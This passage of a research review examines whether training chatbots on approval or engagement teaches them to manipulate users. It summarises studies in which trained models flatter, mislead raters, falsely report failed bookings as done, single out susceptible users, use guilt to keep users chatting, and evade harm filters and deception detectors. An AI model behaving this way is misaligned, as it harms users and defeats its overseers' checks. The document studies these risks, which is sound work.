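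Individual feedback also increases the reward a system can get by changing the user. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob learns to love conspiracy theories and then rates them highly. If a company pools his ratings with those of a million people who still dislike conspiracy theories, his new ratings barely affect the shared reward model, but they can dominate a reward model of his own. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the gradual version of this process "preference laundering", where a system appears to serve a user's wishes while shifting them towards its own ends.

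Pooling ratings doesn't fully protect users, because one chatbot can still give different answers to different people. Williams and colleagues found that trained models can single out susceptible users, and a memory profile would give a model more information to do this with.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that individual reward models still have a benefit, since they could reflect the views of people with unusual preferences, whom a model of average preferences leaves out. It also warns of sycophancy and echo chambers, but describes a safeguard. Its reward model only picks among answers the language model has already written, so it can't choose a manipulative answer unless the language model produces one. This safeguard would weaken if a company used the individual reward to train the language model itself, because training would make high-scoring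 answers more common.

A shortage of ratings is another obstacle. Meta's users leave a heart on about one reply in a thousand, so someone who receives ten replies a day would leave one roughly every three months. A company can get around this by using data from all its users to learn which features of answers people react to, such as warmth or bluntness, and using the individual's data only to learn how much each feature matters to them. It can also use engagement, because every further message and return visit supplies data without a rating. It is therefore easier to train a model for an individual with an engagement proxy than with an approval proxy.

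Hackenburg and colleagues' personalized reward model learned from thousands of people's conversations which replies tend to persuade someone with given characteristics and opinions. It had no record of how the participant had reacted to a chatbot on earlier days, and it didn't learn from that participant afterwards. The finding that personalization adds less than 1 percentage point is good evidence about the effect of personal details in a short conversation, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of months of memory or of training on one person's feedback, which are the methods a product designed for engagement would use.

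### How to test memory and individual training

A suitable experiment would follow volunteers for about six months as they used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three versions:

- a chatbot without memory, trained on everyone's feedback
- the same chatbot with memory
- the same chatbot with memory and a reward model that keeps learning from that person's ratings and return visits.

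The researchers would not instruct any of the versions to persuade. To test the amplification argument, they would build all three versions on each of two models, one known to be more persuasive than the other, for a total of six groups. They would keep the proxy the same across both models.

Every two weeks, participants would use the chatbot to help answer questions with checkable answers, such as which of two loans costs less or whether a health claim is true. They would state their own view first, because the chatbot can only be sycophantic if it knows what they think. The researchers would score the accuracy of participants' final answers and compare it with their ratings and return visits over the same period.

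If the amplification argument is right, individual training should raise ratings and return visits while making people's answers less accurate than in the other versions. The loss of accuracy should be larger with the more persuasive model. If the sceptics are right, the loss should be about the same with both models, or shrink over the six months as users grow wary. Individual training might instead make people's answers more accurate, for example by finding the kind of explanation each person understands best.

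In the final weeks, the researchers could swap reward models between participants. For some questions, the chatbot would write 20 answers and another participant's reward model would pick one. If people made more mistakes with answers picked by their own reward model than with answers picked by a stranger's, the system would have learned what sways them in particular. If they made equally many mistakes with both, it would only have learned to be more agreeable.

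The experiment would have to be large. If accuracy scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, researchers would need about 900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between them. To have the same chance of detecting that the loss of accuracy is 2 points larger with one model than with the other, they would need about 1,800 in each group, or nearly 11,000 people across the six groups. Since the experiment might mislead some participants, the researchers would need to choose questions on which a wrong answer would do little harm, correct mistakes afterwards and let an independent monitor end any version that clearly caused harm.

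## Does skill at changing opinions carry over to winning approval and attention?

Most experiments on newer models measure how far a chatbot can move people towards a policy stance they didn't already hold. Approval and engagement proxies instead reward a chatbot for being liked, believed and used again. A chatbot that lists good objections might convince a man that putting his savings into his cousin's restaurant is a bad idea, but he might still prefer a chatbot that called the plan inspired.

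In the effort-split model, k is skill at raising the proxy by influencing people. If that skill has little to do with changing opinions on policy, the measured rise in persuasiveness is weak evidence that k is rising.

The contest between AI and expert debaters offers some evidence that an AI can become less persuasive without holding people's attention less well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that restricting the AI to human length and speed made it less persuasive, but people kept talking to it for about as long, 6.4 turns on average compared with 6.5. The participants were paid and limited to ten turns, so this is only a rough guide to what holds attention in everyday use.

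### Changing opinions and prompting actions

Giving a thumbs-up and returning to a chatbot are actions, so it matters whether chatbots that are good at changing opinions are also good at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their support for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear war, facial recognition or protecting trees, and for the organization behind it. About four in five then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards everyone could sign the petition with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

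The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points (pp) in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 pp in the second, in March 2026. In the first experiment, they also led people to give the organization 8 pence more out of a bonus of 50 pence to £4. People were also 11.3 pp more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organization when they could switch it to another charity. The conversations had a much weaker effect on a dull clicking task that earned money for the cause, and this effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.

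AI can therefore prompt actions as well as change opinions, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that prompted the most action. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

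The clearest difference between changing opinions and getting signatures was in the effect of information. In the first experiment, telling models to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, giving facts was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose did best, at 23.7 points. Across conditions, the amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in support (r = 0.87 and 0.85) but not with the change in signing (r =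 −0.15 and −0.16).

Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the political distinction between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters. A user hoping to hear that his plan is good is more like a supporter, since he needs encouragement more than new reasons.

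The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the 0.18 across eight conditions with one from −0.60 to 0.79. Signing also varied little between strategies, which makes any relationship hard to detect. The finding about information is firmer, because it comes from randomly assigning about 1,000 people to each strategy. But signing a petition takes only a minute and isn't a judgement of the chatbot, so the study shows only that a model's effect on opinions can be a poor guide to its other effects.

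### Winning approval by agreeing

Three experiments on advice measured approval directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how often 11 models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, where readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

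The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference the sycophantic version made on scales from 1 to 7.

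| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

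This closely fits the first premise of the amplification argument. The same sycophantic replies earned higher ratings, made people keener to return and left them less willing to make amends. But this took little persuasive skill, because the replies pushed people in a direction they were already inclined to go. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Neither a warm, friendly style nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed their judgements of the conflict.

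The size of the approval gain is harder to interpret because the table compares approval with condemnation. In the live chat, as described in a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect how much people dislike being condemned, and a frank but tactful adviser might score nearly as well as a flatterer. The study had no neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral replies as agreement.

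The live conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so it is unclear how many of those participants owed someone an apology. The imagined conflicts give better evidence of harm because the forum's readers provided an outside judgement, although that judgement reflects the norms of one online community.

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more. In the live chat, participants rated their competence 8% higher and their integrity 9% higher, and often described them as "objective" or "fair". A chatbot that gains a user's trust by agreeing might more easily persuade that user of something else later. Cheng and colleagues studied single interactions, so they couldn't test this.

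### Holding people who want to leave

Engagement proxies count time and messages whether or not the user enjoys them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six apps, each ending with a farewell. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the farewell on average used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as guilt or a hint of something interesting to come. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used these tactics.

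To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a farewell, received one of six scripted replies, and could either leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

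| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

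All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. Curiosity explained part of the extra time when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Of 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, but a company that looked only at session length would have counted their messages as a success.

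The hint that kept people engaged longest did not raise their intention to quit, so a company tracking lost customers would have little reason to remove it. The needier and more forceful replies might score worse if engagement were measured over a longer period. However, the quitting scores come from people imagining an app, and nobody in these experiments decided whether to come back the next day.

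The tactics needed almost no capability, since each was a short, fixed reply. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after 15 minutes. The extra time was under a minute and a half, and these replies depend on the user saying goodbye. In data from three chatbots, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, though the share rose above half in very long ones. A more capable model could perhaps find a better way to keep each user, or act before the user tries to leave, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't compare models.

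### Warmth over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed users for long enough to test whether people tire of a chatbot that tries to be liked. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding it to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made the model more "relationship-seeking", meaning warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings and experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

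The researchers made five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to chat with one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey a month later.

Over the four weeks, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. The gap in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. But people with warm versions reported feeling 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than it did with cold versions. They also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

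For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at the end of the week's chats increased. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency and estimate that warm versions produced one more such case per 23 users than cold versions did. The classification uses only the direction of each person's changes, so it includes very small ones.

These results support the sceptics on approval, since participants partly corrected their ratings of warmth within a month. They are less reassuring about engagement, because participants still wanted to continue after some of the pleasure had faded. But the researchers paid people to attend the sessions, so attendance didn't measure how much they would have used each version by choice. When participants could spend their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, 44% did, with no significant difference on average between the warm and cold versions.

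Ratings and attachment peaked when the model was steered towards warmth at a strength of +0.5, and were lower at +1. A chatbot can be too friendly, whereas a persuader gains from every further good argument. A company that optimized for approval would stop short of maximum warmth, though not necessarily at a level that is good for users. Increasing the strength from −1.5 to +1.5 also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy from 36.9% to 88.6%.

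One result suggests that a chatbot can argue with users without losing their approval. Half of the participants discussed policy questions with an AI that argued for one side, and the other half discussed their feelings. The policy group rated the chatbot 4.3 points more helpful than the others did and, over the whole month, about equally engaging. But people in that group chose their own topics and may often have agreed with the AI's side, so the result doesn't show how people rate a chatbot that contradicts them.

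### Which abilities the two have in common

Both kinds of influence require fluent writing. But fluency can't explain much future growth in either, because current models already write coherently.

Writing at length also seems to help with both changing opinions and winning approval. It made the AI more persuasive in the contest with debaters, and reward models sometimes score longer answers higher. But an answer that takes too long to read may lose the user's goodwill.

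Understanding the user helps with both persuasion and winning approval, but probably not equally. To persuade someone, a chatbot has to find the objection that matters to them, but to flatter them it only has to find out what they would like to hear. Personal details hardly increased opinion change in the British experiments, whereas memory profiles made several models much more sycophantic. The first finding is about the effect on people and the second is about how models behave, but knowing the user still appears to change how much a chatbot agrees far more than how well it argues.

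Finding evidence against someone's view mostly helps to change opinions, while agreeing, being warm and hinting at something more to come mostly help to win approval or time. In the experiments on agreement, warmth and hinting, researchers changed an instruction, a scripted reply or the strength of a steering vector, and kept the underlying model the same. These behaviours therefore look more like settings that training can adjust than skills that models acquire slowly. That weakens the third premise of the amplification argument, that greater persuasive capability makes influence easier, because this kind of influence was already easy. A flawed proxy can also do harm with a model that argues badly, and the harm may depend more on optimization pressure than on capability.

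Argumentative skill could still make sycophancy more harmful once a chatbot has taken the user's side. A weak model might tell the man with the restaurant plan that it sounds wonderful. A stronger one could add two dozen claims about family businesses, local demand and returns on investment. He might click thumbs-up either way, but the second answer could leave him much more certain of the plan and harder to dissuade. In the effort-split model, this would raise the harm done by each unit of influence without changing how much influence the proxy rewards. Researchers could test this by repeating the live-chat experiment on personal conflicts with sycophantic and frank versions of both an older and a newer model. If the newer model's sycophancy shifted people's judgements more than the older model's did, greater persuasive capability would be adding to the harm.

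Kirk and colleagues also collected data on moral persuasion, donations and willingness to continue the study, but have left those results for a separate paper. The results could show whether the warmth that makes a chatbot likeable also makes it more persuasive.

### Tracking approval across releases

The closest evidence to a trend across releases is about how models behave. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched their own model set to a relationship-seeking strength of about +0.28, somewhat below the level people liked best. In their tests, a full unit of strength added about 2.4 points, so the remaining gap is about half a point, or roughly six months at that rate. If people's tastes stay the same, making models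 warmer beyond that point would start to lower their ratings, and training on approval would stop rewarding it.

That series doesn't measure how the answers affect users. No published series appears to track how much approval or attention successive models can win by influencing people.

Such a series would need to separate influence from quality. To measure approval, researchers could have each model answer the same questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to get the highest possible rating. Experts would check both answers for accuracy and usefulness. Any rise in users' ratings that better answers don't explain would be approval won through influence. To measure attention, researchers could record how long people stay after they have what they came for, and how often they return over the following weeks without being paid to. Each test should also include an independent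 measure of whether the user benefited, such as whether their final answer to a factual question is correct.

Researchers should also give the same models a standard test of opinion change to see whether the two abilities rise together. This would require more models than experiments have compared so far. Even with exact scores, researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

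## Does training on approval or engagement teach models to influence users?

Chatbots can win approval and hold attention by being sycophantic or discouraging users from leaving, but in those experiments the researchers told the chatbot how to behave. The amplification argument requires that training on ratings or usage alone produce such behaviour. Researchers have tested this mainly on small open models, often with other language models playing the users. OpenAI encountered the problem by accident in 2025, in a product that the public was using.

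### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams and colleagues took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024 after training it to behave safely, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users described a problem such as gambling or drinking and wanted encouragement to carry on. Others asked whether to try something risky for the first time. A third group asked a question that revealed their politics. A fourth wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see.

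Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot replied to the simulated users in conversations of one or two turns.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up clicks and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down clicks.
4. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down, then began the next round with the updated chatbot.

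Within a few rounds, the trained chatbot was doing things the original almost never did. One simulated user, a pharmacist, wanted to sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot called the plan clever and suggested watching the stock so that nobody would notice. When a booking failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When users were undecided about a risky choice, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

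Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't measure how often real users would. But the original model's safety training discouraged harmful replies, and random variation still produced enough of them for the new training to reinforce.

A real chatbot would also meet users who want sound advice. In a further experiment, most of the users with personal problems rewarded such advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, as it might from a memory feature, and the profiles of susceptible users mentioned traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly, because this earned high ratings from both groups.

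The chatbot learned whom to encourage even faster in another version, where the profiles didn't mention gullibility. Half the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others' only in a preference for red over blue. When the opening messages gave no clue about who was susceptible, the chatbot had to work it out during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

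Such concentrated harm is hard to find by reading a random sample. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 30 at random has a 55% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

These results support the second premise of the amplification argument, that optimization pushes a model towards whatever raises the proxy more easily. They provide less evidence about persuasive skill, because the users with personal problems or strong political views already wanted to hear what the chatbot learned to tell them. It had to change someone's mind only in the conversations about risky choices and bookings. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where Carroll and colleagues' theorem would predict a stronger incentive to influence people, but training became so unstable that harm did not increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations.

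### Raters who cannot check the answer

Simulated users have whatever weaknesses the researchers give them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested their trained models on real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for post-training that relies on people's judgements.

Researchers trained two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B. They trained Llama to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice, and DeepSeek-Coder to write programs. After the training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

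| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

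Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval didn't come from greater correctness. The question-answering model had invented evidence before training, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

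The explanation for these results is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut each text off after about 482 tokens, when the average text had about 5,000. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the text that remained didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model received none of the text. The chatbot therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound correct. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

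Carroll had also co-led the study with simulated users. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to using this experiment as evidence of what ordinary training does. They repeated one of its three cases with the full texts, the newer Llama 3.1 and a prompt that had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original. When they went back to the shortened texts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

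They did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes became more convincing. The original finding that people accepted more wrong answers still holds for the models Wen and colleagues trained.

The effort-split model suggests a way to reconcile the two results. Cutting off the text reduces a, the chatbot's skill at helping, almost to zero, so nearly all of its effort goes into influence. When the chatbot and the reward model both have the full text, being right becomes an easier way to score well. Training on ratings is therefore most likely to teach a model to mislead when it can't do the task, or when the rater can't tell whether it has. People who ask about a medical symptom or an investment often can't tell whether the answer is right.

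### Competing for an audience

An engagement proxy rewards a message for beating its competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and Qwen3 8B from 2025, write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In the training method that did better on average, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

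GPT-4o then checked new sales pitches for misrepresentation and new statements and posts for disinformation. The table shows the results for the better method.

| Text and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with misrepresentation or disinformation, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
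| Campaign statements, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The increases occurred even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. However, the increases are smaller than the published summary suggests. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two Llama models trained by different methods. The Llama model with the 6.3% gain produced 5.7% more misrepresentation.

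The falsehoods also varied in seriousness. One post reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news story said at least 78, and one sales pitch included an invented claim that a watch case was made of silicone.

Llama's social media posts are an exception. They won more contests while containing less disinformation, so pleasing an audience doesn't always push a model towards falsehood. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, so retraining itself may have caused some of the increase. Comparing these models with one trained on randomly chosen texts would help separate the effect of retraining from that of the audience's choices.

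El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its success rate with simulated customers.

Real engagement data can also teach a model to write more persuasively. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a project in which Singh, Singla and others searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author that made similar points but received very different numbers of likes. They trained a small model on explanations of why one tweet in each pair did better, and it surpassed GPT-4 in persuasiveness. They were trying to make the model persuasive, so the project shows that likes contain usable information about influence, but not that a company would accidentally teach a chatbot to influence people.

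Advertising and usage goals give companies more reason to train in these ways. Advertising income tends to rise with the time people spend in an app, so engagement becomes more valuable even if advertisers don't affect the chatbot's answers. If a company also earns money when users buy what the chatbot recommends, changing users' minds becomes part of the target. Recommendation systems are already trained on engagement. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that raised time in the app by 0.30% when trained directly on users' feedback and by 0.27% when trained on a reward model. The report recommends direct feedback partly because it avoids errors in the reward model, but direct feedback would not correct for weaknesses in users' own judgement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator,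 built from the engagement logs of 2.5 million people, that predicts whether someone will like, share or comment on an item. Meta had to wait a week to measure engagement with its characters, but a company with a good simulator could train on predicted engagement immediately.

### Optimization pressure and capability

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives mathematically when training against a fixed reward makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealized version of training, the probability of each possible reply is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reward for that reply and β is the optimization pressure. Sycophancy rises exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among replies that agree than among replies that correct the user.

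The table applies the formula to two hypothetical models, assuming that agreeing with a false belief always scores one point more than correcting it. Before training, one model agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time, and the other did so only 1% of the time because it was more confident about the facts.

| Optimization pressure (β) | Agreement, model that began at 20% | Agreement, model that began at 1% |
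|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 65% | 7% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |

A model's knowledge gives some protection, because if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has few examples of that agreement to reinforce. But a company can erode this protection by optimizing harder for approval or engagement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a few very highly rated replies can make a reward that reduces sycophancy under light optimization increase it under stronger optimization. Suppose that replies correcting the user score 0, while 99% of agreeing replies score −1 and the other 1% are charming enough to score 5. If a model starts at 20% agreement, an optimization pressure of 0.5 lowers the rate to 15%, but a pressure of 1 raises it to 32%. A company that tested the reward only at the lower pressure would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy. A more persuasive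 model might write more of these charming replies, so the reversal would happen at a lower pressure.

In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also cite earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, which suggests that greater knowledge does not always prevent sycophancy.

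A direct test of the amplification argument would vary a model's ability and keep the proxy the same. Williams and colleagues came close when they repeated their training on three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour emerged at all three sizes. But they had not tuned the training as carefully as they had for Llama, and they regard the results as a lower bound on how harmful the models could become. Differences between the three sizes could therefore reflect how well the training settings suited each model. All three models are also far less capable than the leading chatbots of 2026.

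### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

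With a mixed score, r = αq + (1 − α)s, such a change could make flattery score higher than frankness. In the earlier example, with α at 0.8, a frank answer scored 0.72 and a clumsily flattering one scored 0.66. If a new reward lowers α to 0.7, the frank answer scores 0.63 and the same flattering answer scores 0.64, even though the model is no better at flattery.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

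By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company reversed the change within days, but to do so staff had to overrule approval figures that favoured the new version. By contrast, the problem with version 12 of Meta's characters showed up in the engagement figures. The flattery was also obvious enough for people to notice over a weekend. A version that won the same approval by leaving out inconvenient facts might have stayed in use for much longer.

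OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to changes in training signals and memory, and its account doesn't mention any increase in persuasive capability. The episode is therefore evidence about optimization pressure. It shows that a company can cause harm by giving approval more weight, whether or not its model has become more persuasive.

### Sycophancy in later releases

After the episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in its release process and to block releases over such problems even when A/B tests looked good. Independent results since then don't show a simple decline in sycophancy.

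In Jain and colleagues' test with stories of personal conflict, GPT 5.1, from November 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT 4.1 Mini, from April 2025. But GPT 4.1 Mini is a smaller and cheaper model, so the difference may have little to do with OpenAI's new tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both came out before GPT 5.1, yet were less sycophantic when they had no information about the user. The clearest sign of progress is that a memory profile had a significant effect on GPT 4.1 Mini but not on GPT 5.1.

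A developer's sycophancy score and an independent one may also measure different things. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief as sycophancy, but note that other researchers include excessive praise, emotional validation and reluctance to disagree. A company could train its chatbot to correct false statements and leave it just as ready to approve of a bad plan. This is more plausible because Kirk and colleagues found that models became warmer between 2023 and 2025, and that making their own model warmer also made it more sycophantic.

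*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes between efficacy, how far manipulation changes people's beliefs and decisions, and propensity, how often the model uses manipulative tactics. It covers public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and adds measurements of propensity to the tests that Google had published for Gemini 3 Pro. If training on approval teaches a chatbot to try to influence users more often, its propensity should rise even if its efficacy stays the same. Most of the experiments on opinion change can't detect this because they instruct the model to persuade.

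### What correction leaves in place

Williams and colleagues tested two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour that their simulated users rewarded. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety examples had worked.

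The other was a filter that used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried giving the filter a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried training the chatbot with the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best.

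In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o mini was less likely to recognize as harmful. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned from borderline replies that had passed and went on to write replies the filter would have rejected.

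General tests can miss the behaviour too. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests often barely changed after training on the simulated users' ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's. The tests didn't include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Inspecting a model's reasoning or internal calculations is not a reliable remedy either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Wen and colleagues tried a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. The method had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with the two simplest tests.

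Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts just enough from the reward for agreement to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where agreeing scores one point more than correcting, the penalty would be one point, and the model that began at 20% agreement would stay there. The correction would not reduce the sycophancy the model already had. A company would also have to recognize which beliefs are false, or the penalty would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

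The most successful correction in these studies replaced approval with a direct measure of the goal. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This works only where a company can check the outcome, which is rarely possible for personal advice.

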